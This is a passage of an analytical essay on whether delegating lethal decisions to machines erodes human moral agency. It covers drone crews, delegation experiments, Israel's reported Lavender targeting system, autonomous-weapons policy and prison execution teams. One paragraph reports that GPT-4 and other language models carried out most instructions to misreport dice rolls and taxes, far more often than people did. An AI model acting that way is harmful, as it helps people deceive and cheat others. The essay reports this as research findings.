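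Two of Lee's interviewees reached a point where they could no longer kill. One was Jake, whose crew had authority to strike either of two people but could not hit both. He asked himself what right he had to decide which of them would live for another sixty years and have grandchildren. He showed the moral seriousness that Scharre hopes for. But the crews in such cases had positively identified lawful targets, so refusing to strike them would not have spared a civilian.

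Feelings can also push crews towards firing. Many of Lee's interviewees thought of themselves as protectors of the troops below. Johnny, a pilot, was watching over soldiers when a bomb hidden under a puddle blew up their vehicle, and the feeling of impotence stayed with him. Ross told Lee that adrenaline builds up before a strike and subsides after it. When civilians are nearby and the crew has to hold fire, leaving a dangerous person alive, "you don't get that kind of pressure release". Ross found this restraint harder to bear than killing. If an officer felt as he did and was thinking of the soldiers the man with the van might attack, her conscience might lead her to approve the strike on the workshop sooner.

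To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would have to record how crew members felt after one strike, then track how often they held fire on later ones and whether the strikes they declined would have killed bystanders. The surveys measured distress but not conduct. Campo asked about both, but he relied on what people remembered and were willing to tell a senior officer.

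## Experiments on distance, delegation and felt responsibility

Unlike Campo, experimenters can choose at random who acts directly, who acts from a distance and who delegates the decision, and then compare what people do. Since they can't ask anyone to kill a person, they have asked volunteers to grind up ladybugs, draw a rubber knife across a research assistant's throat, report dice rolls for a few cents and order missile strikes in a simulation. Each experiment tests part of the argument that a person who decides on a killing feels the burden of it and then holds back.

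### Killing ladybugs by video link

In 2017 the psychologist Abraham Rutchick and his colleagues tested whether people kill more readily from a distance. According to Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier*, they showed 317 students a black box with a conveyor belt and falsely told them that it ground up ladybugs. Each student received ten ladybugs in plastic capsules and was told to kill at least two. Some students sat two feet from the machine. The others worked from another room, where they could see and hear it by video link, and half of them believed the machine was on the other side of the country.

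Students who sat beside the machine killed fewer ladybugs than remote students did. Remote students who believed the machine was across the country did not kill significantly more than those who believed it was in the same building. Rutchick and his colleagues conclude that psychological remoteness matters more than physical distance. Pacific Standard reports the direction of the effect but gives no group averages, so its size is unclear from that account.

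The experiment tests whether distance weakens restraint, but not whether it does so by reducing felt responsibility, because a count of dead ladybugs does not show what anyone felt. It also does not test delegation, since every student decided for himself or herself. If the result carries over to killing people, it is a problem for defenders of human deciders, because the officer who approves the workshop strike is in the position of the remote students, who killed more even though they could see and hear the machine.

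Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the 1960s had a similar result with human victims. *The Effect of Distance on Moral Engagement* notes that when an authority figure told participants to hurt someone as a punishment, they obeyed less if the victim was physically closer. Participants believed they were hurting a real person, which makes this better evidence than the ladybug experiment. But they were deciding whether to obey an order, which is not the choice facing an officer who wants to approve a strike.

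An insect experiment casts doubt on the idea that people who have killed hold back more next time. Martens and colleagues (2007) had people put bugs into a modified coffee grinder that they believed worked. Those who began by killing five bugs went on to kill more later, according to Macmillan's *Does Killing Beget Killing?*, a figure in a psychology textbook, which attributes the increase to self-justification. Someone who is uneasy about having killed can decide that it was fine, and killing again fits with that decision. On this explanation, the unease leads to more killing. The first five bugs may also have got people used to the task, but that would not support the idea that killing makes people hold back either.

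### Pretending to hurt someone

In *Simulating Murder*, Cushman, Gray and colleagues (2012) studied how 108 volunteers reacted to violence that everyone knew was harmless. They measured how much the volunteers' blood vessels tightened, which is a sign of stress. One group carried out five pretend attacks, including hitting a research assistant's padded shin with a hammer, firing a replica handgun into his face and smacking a realistic baby doll against a table. Another group watched someone else do all this. A third made similar movements with no violent meaning, such as cutting a cardboard loaf with a rubber knife.

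| What participants did | Rise in vascular resistance before the act | After the act |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out the pretend attacks | 75 | 47 |
| Watched someone else carry them out | 34 | 10 |
| Made similar harmless movements | 29 | −28 |

Before the act, the gap between attackers and watchers was a little over half a standard deviation. It was already there before anyone had carried out or watched an attack. The researchers lost the physical measurements of 33 people to faulty equipment and other problems, so the groups were small. On a questionnaire afterwards, the attackers did not report feeling worse than the watchers.

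This supports the first step of the argument, that doing violence weighs on a person in a way that watching it does not. But the attackers knew that no one would be hurt, so they seem to have reacted to the look and feel of the action rather than the thought of a victim. Cushman and colleagues warn that signing a torture order or pressing the button that releases a bomb may not trigger this reaction, because neither movement resembles violence, even though both do terrible harm. An officer who approves strikes from a console could therefore lack this part of the burden. She may still react to knowing what the missile will do, as the sensor operator who held his breath beside Lee apparently did.

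Cushman and colleagues also tested whether bodily reactions were related to moral judgement. They gave another 108 people a stressful arithmetic task and asked them about pushing someone off a sinking lifeboat to save the rest. Among the 51 with usable data, people whose blood vessels tightened more during the arithmetic rated the push as less acceptable (a correlation of −0.31, which would account for about a tenth of the variation in ratings). The relationship disappeared when participants had to answer yes or no. This is thin evidence that a stronger reaction goes with more restraint, and it concerns only people's opinions about a hypothetical case.

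### Blame and guilt after delegating

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) reports an experiment at a German university in which people could delegate a task that affected a stranger. The 149 participants solved ten picture puzzles, then chose whether to let their own answers determine the stranger's bonus or to delegate the task. Of these, 76 could delegate to another participant and 73 to an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the people in the room, as in the workshop case. Participants then said how much they would add to or take from the pay of the person who had decided for them, up to €4 either way, for each possible outcome.

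After a good outcome, delegating made no significant difference to how much people received. After a bad one, people who had delegated to the machine received an average of €1.30, compared with €0.85 for those who had done the work themselves. Delegating to a person brought no such benefit, with averages of €0.83 and €0.73. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame onto a machine but not onto another human.

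The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. The result for the machine was barely significant (p = 0.041). The most important comparison is between people who delegated to a machine and people who delegated to a human, and the gap between them was 47 cents. Individual answers typically differed from the average by more than €2, so that gap could easily be chance. Participants did not seem to expect any advantage from the machine either, since 56 per cent delegated to it and 46 per cent to a person, an insignificant difference.

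The abstract refers to decision-makers who "rid themselves of guilt", but the experiment measured how other people treated them. It is therefore evidence about whether responsibility lapses, and only indirect evidence about the burden of killing. Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017) did ask participants about guilt, in a game about dividing money. Feier and colleagues report that participants who shared the decision with a machine did not feel significantly less guilty or less responsible than those who shared it with other humans.

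More recent evidence suggests that working with a machine does not reduce the responsibility people assign to a human. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,800 people in four studies to imagine a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. Nothing in the story showed which member had caused it. On a 100-point scale, participants gave a human member between 7 and 14 points more responsibility when the other member was an AI than when it was a person (standardised effects of 0.24 to 0.71). They did so even when they imagined being that member. The researchers found that this was because people saw the AI as less autonomous.

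Imagined guilt about a bank loan is easy to report, and the researchers had not registered their predictions in advance. But the effect appeared in all four studies and runs against people's usual wish to protect themselves. If it holds for weapons, an officer working with an AI would feel more responsible for the deaths at the workshop than one working with a human analyst, though this would not show that she deserved to. The participants took on responsibility for a mistake they had no connection to, which is close to what Elish means by a moral crumple zone.

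### Cheating through a machine

The largest set of experiments on delegation concerns dishonesty. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 8,000 people. The experiments mainly used a die-roll test of honesty. Participants saw ten rolls and earned one cent for each spot they reported, so reporting a six every time paid best. In one experiment, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine to report them.

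| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported each roll themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each of the six numbers | About 75% |
| Chose a set of example reports to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people were free to report for themselves. About half of those offered a machine used it, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first.

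People were somewhat more honest than the dial results suggest. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so someone who chose at random would have looked honest one time in seven. But random choice cannot explain the whole result, because between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial set it to maximum profit. People seem to cheat more when they can benefit without having to state the lie explicitly.

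The dial is also the condition most like activating an autonomous weapon, since the commander leaves the details to the weapon. If vague instructions make wrongdoing easier to ask for, a commander may choose a setting that allows acts he would refuse to approve case by case. That would be a reason to make commanders state exactly what the weapon may do, including how many bystanders it may kill, and a reason to doubt Danaher's suggestion that an opaque trade-off can be a merit.

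Whether the delegate was a machine or a person mattered less. When 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both, they did not ask for significantly more cheating from the machine than from the person. In a version about tax, where undeclared income reduced a donation to the Red Cross, they intended the machine to declare 82.9 per cent of their earnings and the human 85.0 per cent. If these results give an army reason to worry about delegating to machines, they also give it reason to worry about vague orders to human officers.

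Machines and people differed much more in how often they followed instructions. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that people carried out 42 per cent of instructions to cheat fully on the dice, while the language model GPT-4 carried out 93 per cent. On tax, the figures were 26 and 61 per cent. The people who refused gave up money. These results are the best experimental support for keeping a human in the loop, because they show that people sometimes refuse when a machine would comply. However, GPT-4 and the three other models that Köbis and colleagues tested were old by late 2026, and they complied much less often when the instructions ended with an explicit ban on misreporting. A person who refuses to lie may still be willing to approve a strike that her superiors call lawful.

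The experiments link delegation to how people behaved, but they don't show that delegating reduced anyone's guilt. Zoe Rahwan, one of the lead researchers, says that AI creates "a convenient moral distance between people and their actions". Yet when she and her colleagues asked participants about their moral emotions, the answers formed no clear pattern, so it is still a guess that a change in feeling explains the link.

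In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people who involved an AI in dividing money gave the recipient significantly less. Generous people were more likely to involve it than selfish ones, apparently because acting selfishly would have troubled their consciences more. If soldiers behave the same way, those most burdened by killing will be the most eager to delegate it, and an army that lets them choose will leave its strikes to the soldiers who mind killing least. Because participants chose whether to use the AI, part of the drop in giving may reflect who chose to use it rather than the effect of using it.

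Delegation can also improve behaviour. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people acted more for the common good through artificial agents in a game about averting a shared loss. This may be because people who instruct an agent in advance have to settle on a policy before they are tempted to hold back their share. Similarly, a commander might set a stricter limit on civilian deaths in the morning than he would observe that afternoon, with soldiers under fire and his adrenaline up, as Ross described.

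### Acting under orders and with machine advice

People's sense of agency is their feeling of having caused something by their own action. Researchers can measure it indirectly, because people judge the delay between an action and its effect to be shorter when they feel they caused the effect. The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar and her colleagues (2016) used this measure with volunteers who could give another person a painful electric shock in return for a little money. The volunteers judged the delay to be longer when an experimenter ordered them to press the key than when they chose for themselves, which suggests that they felt less agency over the same harmful act when they were following orders.

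In Caspar's later work with military participants (2020), working in a strict hierarchy was associated with a weaker sense of agency, even when participants chose freely. Trained officers had a stronger one. The groups differed in more than their training, so training may not have been the cause, but the result is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants armies to teach people to take responsibility for their decisions. The findings also suggest that a junior officer who approves a strike because everyone above her expects it may have little sense that the decision was hers.

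In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino and colleagues, 2025), cadets played drone operators deciding whether to attack when enemies were present and bystanders were at risk. Sometimes they decided alone and sometimes with an AI that was either aggressive or cautious. The AI's input swayed their decisions in the morally difficult cases. Their implicit sense of agency was higher in those cases, but they said they felt less responsible when either AI helped them.

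Cadets felt less responsible even with the cautious AI, which would not have given them an excuse for attacking, so having any adviser may be enough to make people feel that a decision is less theirs. This need not contradict Nyilasy and colleagues, whose participants felt more responsible beside an AI than beside another person, because the cadets' comparison was with deciding alone. An officer could feel less responsible with an AI than alone, but more responsible than with another person. Heyns wants people to accept responsibility for a death, so the cadets' stated responsibility probably matters more to his argument than the implicit measure, since a person can feel that her hand caused something while thinking that someone else should answer for it.

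### Following a machine that was guessing

Keeping a human in the loop preserves little if she simply follows the machine. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. Participants then saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a symbol for civilian allies. One image reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, then participants answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it might be wrong, but not that it was disagreeing with them at random half the time.

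| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct final answers when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Switched identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision to fire or withdraw when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

People followed the robot about as often whether it was in the room or on a screen, and whether or not it looked human. They followed it more if they thought it was intelligent, and less if they had been confident to begin with. They still deferred to it when switching from civilian to enemy, but less willingly than when switching from enemy to civilian, which suggests that they felt some reluctance about killing even in a simulation.

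The participants had a reason to listen to the robot because they were unsure what they had seen. The task was hard, nobody told them how they were doing, and the online participants rated the robot as better at it than themselves. Their mistake was to assume that the robot was reliable. Had it been more accurate than they were, deferring to it would have saved imaginary lives. The experiment therefore shows that a person's approval adds little protection when the machine is faulty and the person has no way of finding out, but not that machine advice itself makes people's decisions worse.

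Holbrook and colleagues tested civilians on a task that looks nothing like real targeting, and they call for tests with soldiers and police. Salatino and colleagues' experiment with cadets partly answers that call, since its military participants were also swayed by the machine. Wolff found in a dissertation that advice from an AI and from a person swayed choices in moral dilemmas about equally. Tossell and colleagues found the same with their cadets, even though some openly distrusted the robot. One cadet wrote that it was a computer program and "does not know moral correctness".

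Those cadets were not simply obeying, since no more than 8 per cent of their explanations at either stage amounted to following the adviser's orders. Many gave moral reasons, such as that soldiers had signed up to fight and civilians had not. After hearing both recommendations, about a third ended up protecting civilians more than they had at first, and only one protected them less. The second recommendation was the one that favoured civilians, so part of this shift may be deference to the last recommendation they heard. Hearing the case for each side may also have helped them work out what they thought, which would be a reason to design military software that presents the case against its own recommendation.

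People may keep an AI's biases after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had classified images with help from a biased AI kept making its mistakes after the help stopped, and extended them to ambiguous images. The task was not a moral one, but if officers learn a faulty idea of what a fighter looks like from an AI, a period without it would not correct that idea, though the same remedy might work for inattentive endoscopists.

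### From ladybugs to people

Bostyn (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, calls it an open question whether judgements about imaginary dilemmas predict behaviour in real ones. Small changes to a simulation can also alter what people choose. Christen, Narvaez and colleagues (2021), in *Trolley dilemma in the sky*, had Air Force cadets and students fly a simulated drone and choose whether to sacrifice one person to save five. Participants became less willing to do so as that person's social value rose, especially when the mission was military. If the type of mission can affect the same one-for-five choice, results about insects should not be expected to carry over to people unchanged.

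It is unclear whether the small stakes make these experiments exaggerate or understate the danger of delegating. A person who will fudge a die roll for five cents may refuse to delegate when someone could die, in which case the experiments exaggerate the danger. But killing weighs more on the conscience than fudging a die roll, so people have more to gain by delegating it, which would mean the experiments understate the danger. Caspar's shocks are a closer comparison because they caused real pain to someone nearby, though the pain was brief and no one died or lost a relative.

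The findings on deference probably carry over best, because the officer, like Holbrook's participants, has to interpret an unclear picture with a machine's opinion beside it. She may defer more than they did if she is tired and rushed, though training or knowledge of the machine's record could make her defer less. The findings on guilt carry over worst, partly because guilt can take longer to appear than a laboratory session lasts, which is usually about an hour. Bryant, the sensor operator, came to call the strike on five sleeping men murder only in retrospect. No experiment has followed volunteers long enough to show whether a burden of that kind makes them hold back, and the closest attempt, the experiment with bugs in a coffee grinder, had the opposite result.

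## Reports from people who approve targets chosen by machines

The volunteers in Holbrook's experiment had an unclear picture, a machine's opinion and no way to check it. Israeli intelligence officers have described choosing people to bomb in Gaza under much the same conditions. A person approved these attacks, so the officers formally had the role that Heyns and Scharre want a human to keep, but their accounts suggest that little of that role may remain in practice.

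### Twenty seconds per target

The accounts come from an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, which +972 Magazine (2024) published six months into the war. Six intelligence officers, whom the magazine identified only by initials, told him about Lavender, an AI system that marked Palestinians as suspected militants. Abraham wrote that the army treated Lavender's output "as if it were a human decision". According to press coverage reproduced in The Jamiat's *Death by algorithm*, the system had marked 37,000 people.

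Early in the war, according to the extract in Longreads (2024), officers had sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without having to check why the system had picked someone or look at the raw intelligence. One of them said that people in the job often served only as a "rubber stamp", and reported typically spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising the bombing, just to make sure it was a man. At that rate, one person working eight hours a day could review 37,000 names in 26 days.

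A short check can be adequate if someone has already examined the case closely. A senior doctor, for example, may need only 20 seconds to approve a prescription from a junior who has examined the patient. But on this account, nobody had to examine the evidence against the man. Confirming his sex would catch one kind of mistake, but it would not show whether he was a fighter or whether killing him was worth the risk to the people nearby.

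Commanders' decisions and other software had largely determined in advance how much risk to bystanders was acceptable. The copy of the investigation in the AI Incident Database describes a system called "Where's Daddy?", which alerted the army when a targeted man entered his family home, and software that miscalculated the number of non-combatants. The army had also raised the number of civilians a strike was allowed to kill. The Washington Times (2024) repeats Abraham's claim that the army authorised the killing of more than 100 civilians in pursuit of a senior Hamas official. Commanders thus weighed civilian lives against military gain as a policy, for a great many strikes at once. Di Nucci would hold them fully responsible, with good reason, but the judgement about each life that Heyns asks for was missing.

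The officers' feelings are harder to establish. Abraham told Democracy Now! that he had spoken to members of the military who were "shocked by committing atrocities". Another remark, "The machine did it coldly", became a headline, which The Jamiat reprinted. Anyone who says that is treating the machine as the killer, although a person authorised the strike. The shock suggests that some officers came to feel the burden of killing, but if they felt it only afterwards, it did not restrain them at the time. Officers who were troubled are also more likely than others to have talked to a journalist.

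The Israeli army denies the central claim. It says it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives", that its information systems are "merely tools for analysts", and that analysts must independently verify each target. It has called Lavender "simply a database". But some months earlier it had acknowledged "the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to an interview with Abraham in the AI Incident Database.

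Outsiders cannot settle the dispute. Fortune (2024) could not verify the unnamed officers' accounts, and *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that nobody can fully judge such reports without access to the army's systems. The six officers may also not be typical of a large intelligence service. The Conversation reports that another officer, also unnamed, told Middle East Eye that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

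Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal analysis, finds the two accounts partly compatible. In both, software gathers the information and a person then approves the target, but they differ on how much checking happens in between. Both could be true on that point, because the army was describing what its rules require and the officers were describing what they did in the first weeks of a war.

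### Newer weapons in Ukraine

Later reports describe the machines more than the people who use them. According to The Conversation, the American military's Project Maven has supplied AI targeting in the Middle East and Ukraine, but detailed first-hand accounts from people who approve its targets are scarce. Such accounts are also scarce from Ukrainian and Russian drone crews who use AI.

In the summer of 2026, a Russian drone guided by AI killed three Ukrainian civilians. The New York Times reported that the drone was fully autonomous, but Sparrow was not sure. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), he explains that the drone could recognise propane tanks and crash into them, but people had decided to attack gas cylinders, chosen a petrol station and launched the drone towards it. He compares it with Ukrainian drones that chase a person or tank an operator has already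 selected, which are useful where jamming cuts the radio link. Tan complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) that no one can agree on what an autonomous weapon is, so definitions do not settle the question.

For the decider-centred argument, whether a person counts as in or out of the loop matters less than what they did. An operator who selects a man on a screen and then loses the signal is out of the loop for the rest of the flight, and cannot call off the attack if a child runs up. But he has looked at that man and decided to kill him, which is more than the officer with 20 seconds did. The Russian crew chose a place and a kind of object, and may never have thought about who was there. If the aim is to protect moral agency, a rule that only requires human approval is poorly suited to it. A better rule would require that someone has considered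 the evidence about the particular target and could have refused.

### Blame without control

An officer whose judgement has been reduced to a 20-second check may still get the blame when something goes wrong. She would then be in what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. The blame she takes protects the machine's reputation and the people who built it or chose to use it.

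Lukas Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* describes how an army might create such a role. Software speeds up targeting until the people involved become "liability-bearing bottlenecks" who cannot in practice intervene, while senior leaders can say they lacked knowledge or control. Accountability then falls on people at the bottom of the hierarchy, a process Filler calls "moral car washing".

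Suppose Lavender had wrongly listed the man with the van, and an inquiry followed. Investigators would learn from the log who approved the bombing and at what second, but they might not learn who had decided that 20 seconds was long enough to check a target. Filler thinks detailed records can help investigators hold commanders to account, but warns that tracing a decision does not ensure that the right person answers for it.

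People can fairly take responsibility for things they did not directly control. Filler gives the example of a US Navy captain who loses her command because her ship collided with something while she was asleep. She had authority over the crew and was supposed to make sure they could act responsibly without her. The intelligence officers had no comparable authority over Lavender or over the policy on its use, so blaming them alone would be much less fair.

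Abraham complains that AI "allows people to escape accountability". Everyone involved in a strike escapes it if nobody investigates, but when the same army does investigate, the most junior person involved may be the easiest to blame.

### Guilt without a decision

Operators may also blame themselves for killings by an autonomous weapon. Alexander thinks an operator could become morally enmeshed with the machine, and so feel its killings as her own. Most writers assume instead that such a weapon would free its operator from the burden of killing, a prospect that Riesen welcomes and Scharre fears.

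Alexander draws on the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who thought a user and a tool acting together form a single "collective". When a chimpanzee knocks down a banana with a stick, Latour says the chimp plus the stick "reach" it, using a plural verb because they act together. Alexander finds a similar idea in the creed Marines recite about their rifles: "We will become part of each other." A Marine cannot control a bullet once he has fired it, but if someone steps into its path, he will still feel that he shot that person. Alexander expects operators to feel the same about an autonomous weapon, especially one that breaks the laws of war.

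Latour's theory only weakly supports this prediction, because it describes action and doesn't address who feels guilty. The rifle is also an imperfect comparison, because a Marine picks his target before the bullet leaves his control, while an autonomous weapon selects one after it has left its operator's control. The Marine is more like the Ukrainian operator who selects a man and then loses the signal.

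The prediction could still be right. Drone personnel surveyed by Colon Rivera and colleagues were often troubled by something they had witnessed, and Nyilasy's volunteers accepted responsibility for a mistake although nothing connected them to it. Alexander also raises a possibility he thinks Scharre missed, that a soldier who believes killing by machine violates human dignity might be morally injured simply by having to deploy such a machine.

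If Elish and Alexander are both right, an officer could end up with the guilt and the blame for a killing she never really decided on. This would be a problem for Riesen, who wants autonomous weapons to spare soldiers moral injury, and for Heyns, because the officer would bear the burden of a death without having deliberated about it. The risk is greatest in armies that keep a human in the loop just to approve what the software proposes. They could give that person the time, evidence and authority to refuse. If they don't, it would be more honest to name whoever set the policy as the decider.

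### Killing by system

Renic and Schwarz argue that highly systematic killing degrades everyone involved, from the commander to the target, and that it did so long before AI. They are concerned with violence in which calculating, classifying and eliminating efficiently come to matter more than anything else. They do not object to military organisation as such, and point out that the laws of war are themselves standardised.

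One of Renic and Schwarz's historical cases is the Second Boer War. British forces under Lord Kitchener swept the country in drives organised like a sporting shoot, and measured success by a weekly "bag" of people killed, captured and wounded. They removed everything that could sustain the guerrillas, including women and children. Nobody had to ask what a particular farmer had done, because the system had already categorised him. Renic and Schwarz see the same process in other colonial wars, in ethnic cleansing and in genocide, and they expect autonomous weapons to intensify it.

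Claude Eatherly, an American pilot who played a fairly minor part in the bombing of Hiroshima, felt immense guilt about it. In 1959 the philosopher Günther Anders wrote to Eatherly, by then a psychiatric patient, that people could now be used "like screws in a machine" in actions whose effects they could not imagine and would not approve.

Eatherly's case does not fit well with the claim that such systems wear away the agency of the people in them. He was a small part of a very large system, yet his conscience seems to have troubled him greatly. He looks more like Alexander's enmeshed operator. The Boer War case shows more about how a system treats its victims than about what it does to the soldiers. Kitchener also wanted the country cleared, so the drives carried out a human decision. And because Renic and Schwarz chose cases that ended in atrocity, the cases cannot show how often systematic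 methods lead to it.

Some defenders of autonomous weapons deny that people delegate the decision to kill to machines. The philosopher Deane Baker holds that people always make that decision, and the lawyer Kevin Heller argues that the weapon only executes targeting rules people gave it. Renic and Schwarz call this true but incomplete. Engineers train these systems on data and keep updating them, so the people who deploy a weapon may not know what rule it is following, and its improvements may come from mistakes that kill people.

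If the officers described Lavender accurately, it fits Renic and Schwarz's account better than the historical cases do. +972 Magazine's report, published four months after their article, described software that sorted people into a category, an army that authorised officers to accept the result, and a task that had become routine. A human was still in the loop, which suggests that the damage comes from how an army organises the work and that keeping a person there may not prevent it.

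Schwarz returned to the subject in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (September 2026), where she complains that discussion of "responsible AI" has narrowed to whether systems comply with the law, although lawful acts can be unethical. The word "responsibility" comes from the Latin for "to pledge again", and she takes it to imply a relation between people, in which someone answers to those an action affects and treats them as human beings, not as data.

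A word's origin proves little about ethics, but her idea suggests a test, which is whether the officer could tell the man's brother why the army killed him. The officer in the workshop case could describe what she saw and how she weighed the danger to the family next door. An officer who had checked only that the target was male could say little except that he was on the list. That officer would have approved the killing without being able to answer for it, so one part of moral agency would be missing.

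### Anger, fear and revenge

Defenders of autonomous weapons complain that critics compare these weapons with an ideal soldier who is calm and compassionate. Real soldiers lose friends, panic and want revenge. Renic and Schwarz accept that people have murdered innocents out of rage and fear for as long as there have been wars. The roboticist Ronald Arkin concludes that a machine could behave better because it has no emotions to cloud its judgement.

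Renic and Schwarz reply, quoting the philosopher Jonathan Glover, that "cold violence" should disturb us more than rage. Filler adds that a machine that does not seek revenge cannot recognise mercy either. These are fair warnings, but they do not show whether cold violence or rage causes more deaths. In the study by Warner and colleagues, the soldiers who had seen the most intense combat behaved worst, which supports Arkin. This finding applies less to an officer at a distant console, who is in no danger, although Ross's account of adrenaline suggests that the officer may not be calm.

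The two kinds of violence are hard to separate in Gaza. The officers were describing the weeks after 7 October 2023, when Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people in Israel and kidnapped 240. Lavender is software and could not feel a desire for revenge, but people decided how many civilians a strike could kill, and grief and anger may have influenced them. Software can remove emotion from the selection of targets while leaving it in the policy on civilian deaths. A person who approves targets could resist a policy shaped by revenge, but only if they had more than 20 seconds to review each target and were allowed to refuse.

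### What current rules ask of the human

The main American policy, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack. Filler reports that the United States and several allies increasingly place human judgement in the planning stage, when a commander sets the limits on a weapon's operation. On that reading, the commander who gave the workshop weapon an area and a type of target that morning may have exercised enough judgement.

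The directive's stated aim is to make failures less likely and less harmful, and it includes human judgement as a safeguard. If machines became safer without human judgement, the directive would give no obvious reason to keep it. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the American and British principles with NATO's. NATO's come closer to the responsibility claim by requiring "clear human responsibility", but they do not mention how delegation affects the person responsible.

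The American wording may change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. One aim, as quoted by the Office of Senator Gallego, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The deadline passed in early September, but no revised directive appears to have been published by early December. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) worried that a hasty revision could curtail commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. His main concern was the danger to troops, allies and civilians.

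Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who is behind some of the autonomous-weapons provisions in this year's defence bill, says in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm." The bill calls for human judgement but doesn't specify what that would involve, so an officer could comply with little moral reflection.

International talks have produced even less. In November 2026, states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to binding rules. But the convention works by consensus, and the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia maintained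 that existing law was enough.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the final night of talks from the perspective of someone who wanted a treaty. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone. An expert group now has until the end of 2028 to draft a text, and states will decide only then whether it will be binding. The Swiss government called this a "significant step forward". The dispute was over whether to have law at all, and the mandate does not settle what a human decider must do.

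The International Committee of the Red Cross comes closest to adopting the decider-centred argument. In a position paper on autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2026) objects that delegating life-and-death decisions diminishes "the moral agency of the users" as well as the dignity of the people attacked. But its proposed ban on weapons that target people rests more on the victims and the law. In a working paper that August, the ICRC (2026) warned that such weapons might kill soldiers who were wounded or surrendering, and that police forces might adopt them. The ICRC does not want to ban every autonomous weapon. According to Al-Monitor (2026), its other proposed ban covers weapons whose effects the operator cannot adequately predict, which affects whether the operator can fairly be held responsible for them.

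On 3 December, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the ICRC's law blog, repeated the call for a ban on weapons that attack people without human intervention. The title could express concern for the decider, the victim or both. Such a ban would not have covered Lavender as the officers described it, because a person approved each bombing.

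## Executioners, jurors and judges

Courts and prisons divided up the work of killing long before targeting software existed. In an American capital case, a jury or a judge decides that the prisoner should die, other judges review that decision, and years later prison staff carry it out. Different people therefore make the decision and do the killing, whereas the officer in the workshop case does both. Eisenberg, Garvey and Wells (1996) point out in *Jury Responsibility in Capital Sentencing* that the law helps executioners to believe that they did not cause the death, but tries to ensure that jurors feel responsible for the sentence.

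### How execution teams cope

Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo (2005), in *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process*, compared three groups of staff from prisons in three Southern states. Execution teams carried out the killing, support teams comforted the families of the victim and the prisoner, and the other guards had no part in executions. Michael Osofsky did 246 interviews, according to La Nación's *Cómo se enfrentan tareas moralmente reprochables*.

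The researchers measured moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people stop their moral standards from applying to what they are doing. Bandura lists eight of them. People can justify the act, give it a bland name, compare it with something worse, pass responsibility up to an authority or spread it across a group. They can also play down the harm, think of the victim as less than human, or blame the victim for what happens.

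Execution teams justified the killing, denied personal responsibility and dehumanised prisoners more than support teams or uninvolved guards did. Support teams rejected these attitudes, and uninvolved guards rejected them less firmly. The Death Penalty Information Center's *NEW RESOURCE* reports that members of execution teams were far more likely than other guards to agree that the prisoners had lost important human qualities.

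The prisons had divided the work in a way that made responsibility easy to deny. Bandura's own summary, *Moral Disengagement in State Executions*, describes how a team straps down a prisoner. One person secures the left leg, another the right leg, two more each secure an arm and part of the torso, and a fifth secures the head. Each concentrates on doing a small job properly. A guard at San Quentin who had strapped down prisoners' legs in 126 executions said, "I never pulled the trigger." Others placed responsibility on the judges and juries who had made the decision.

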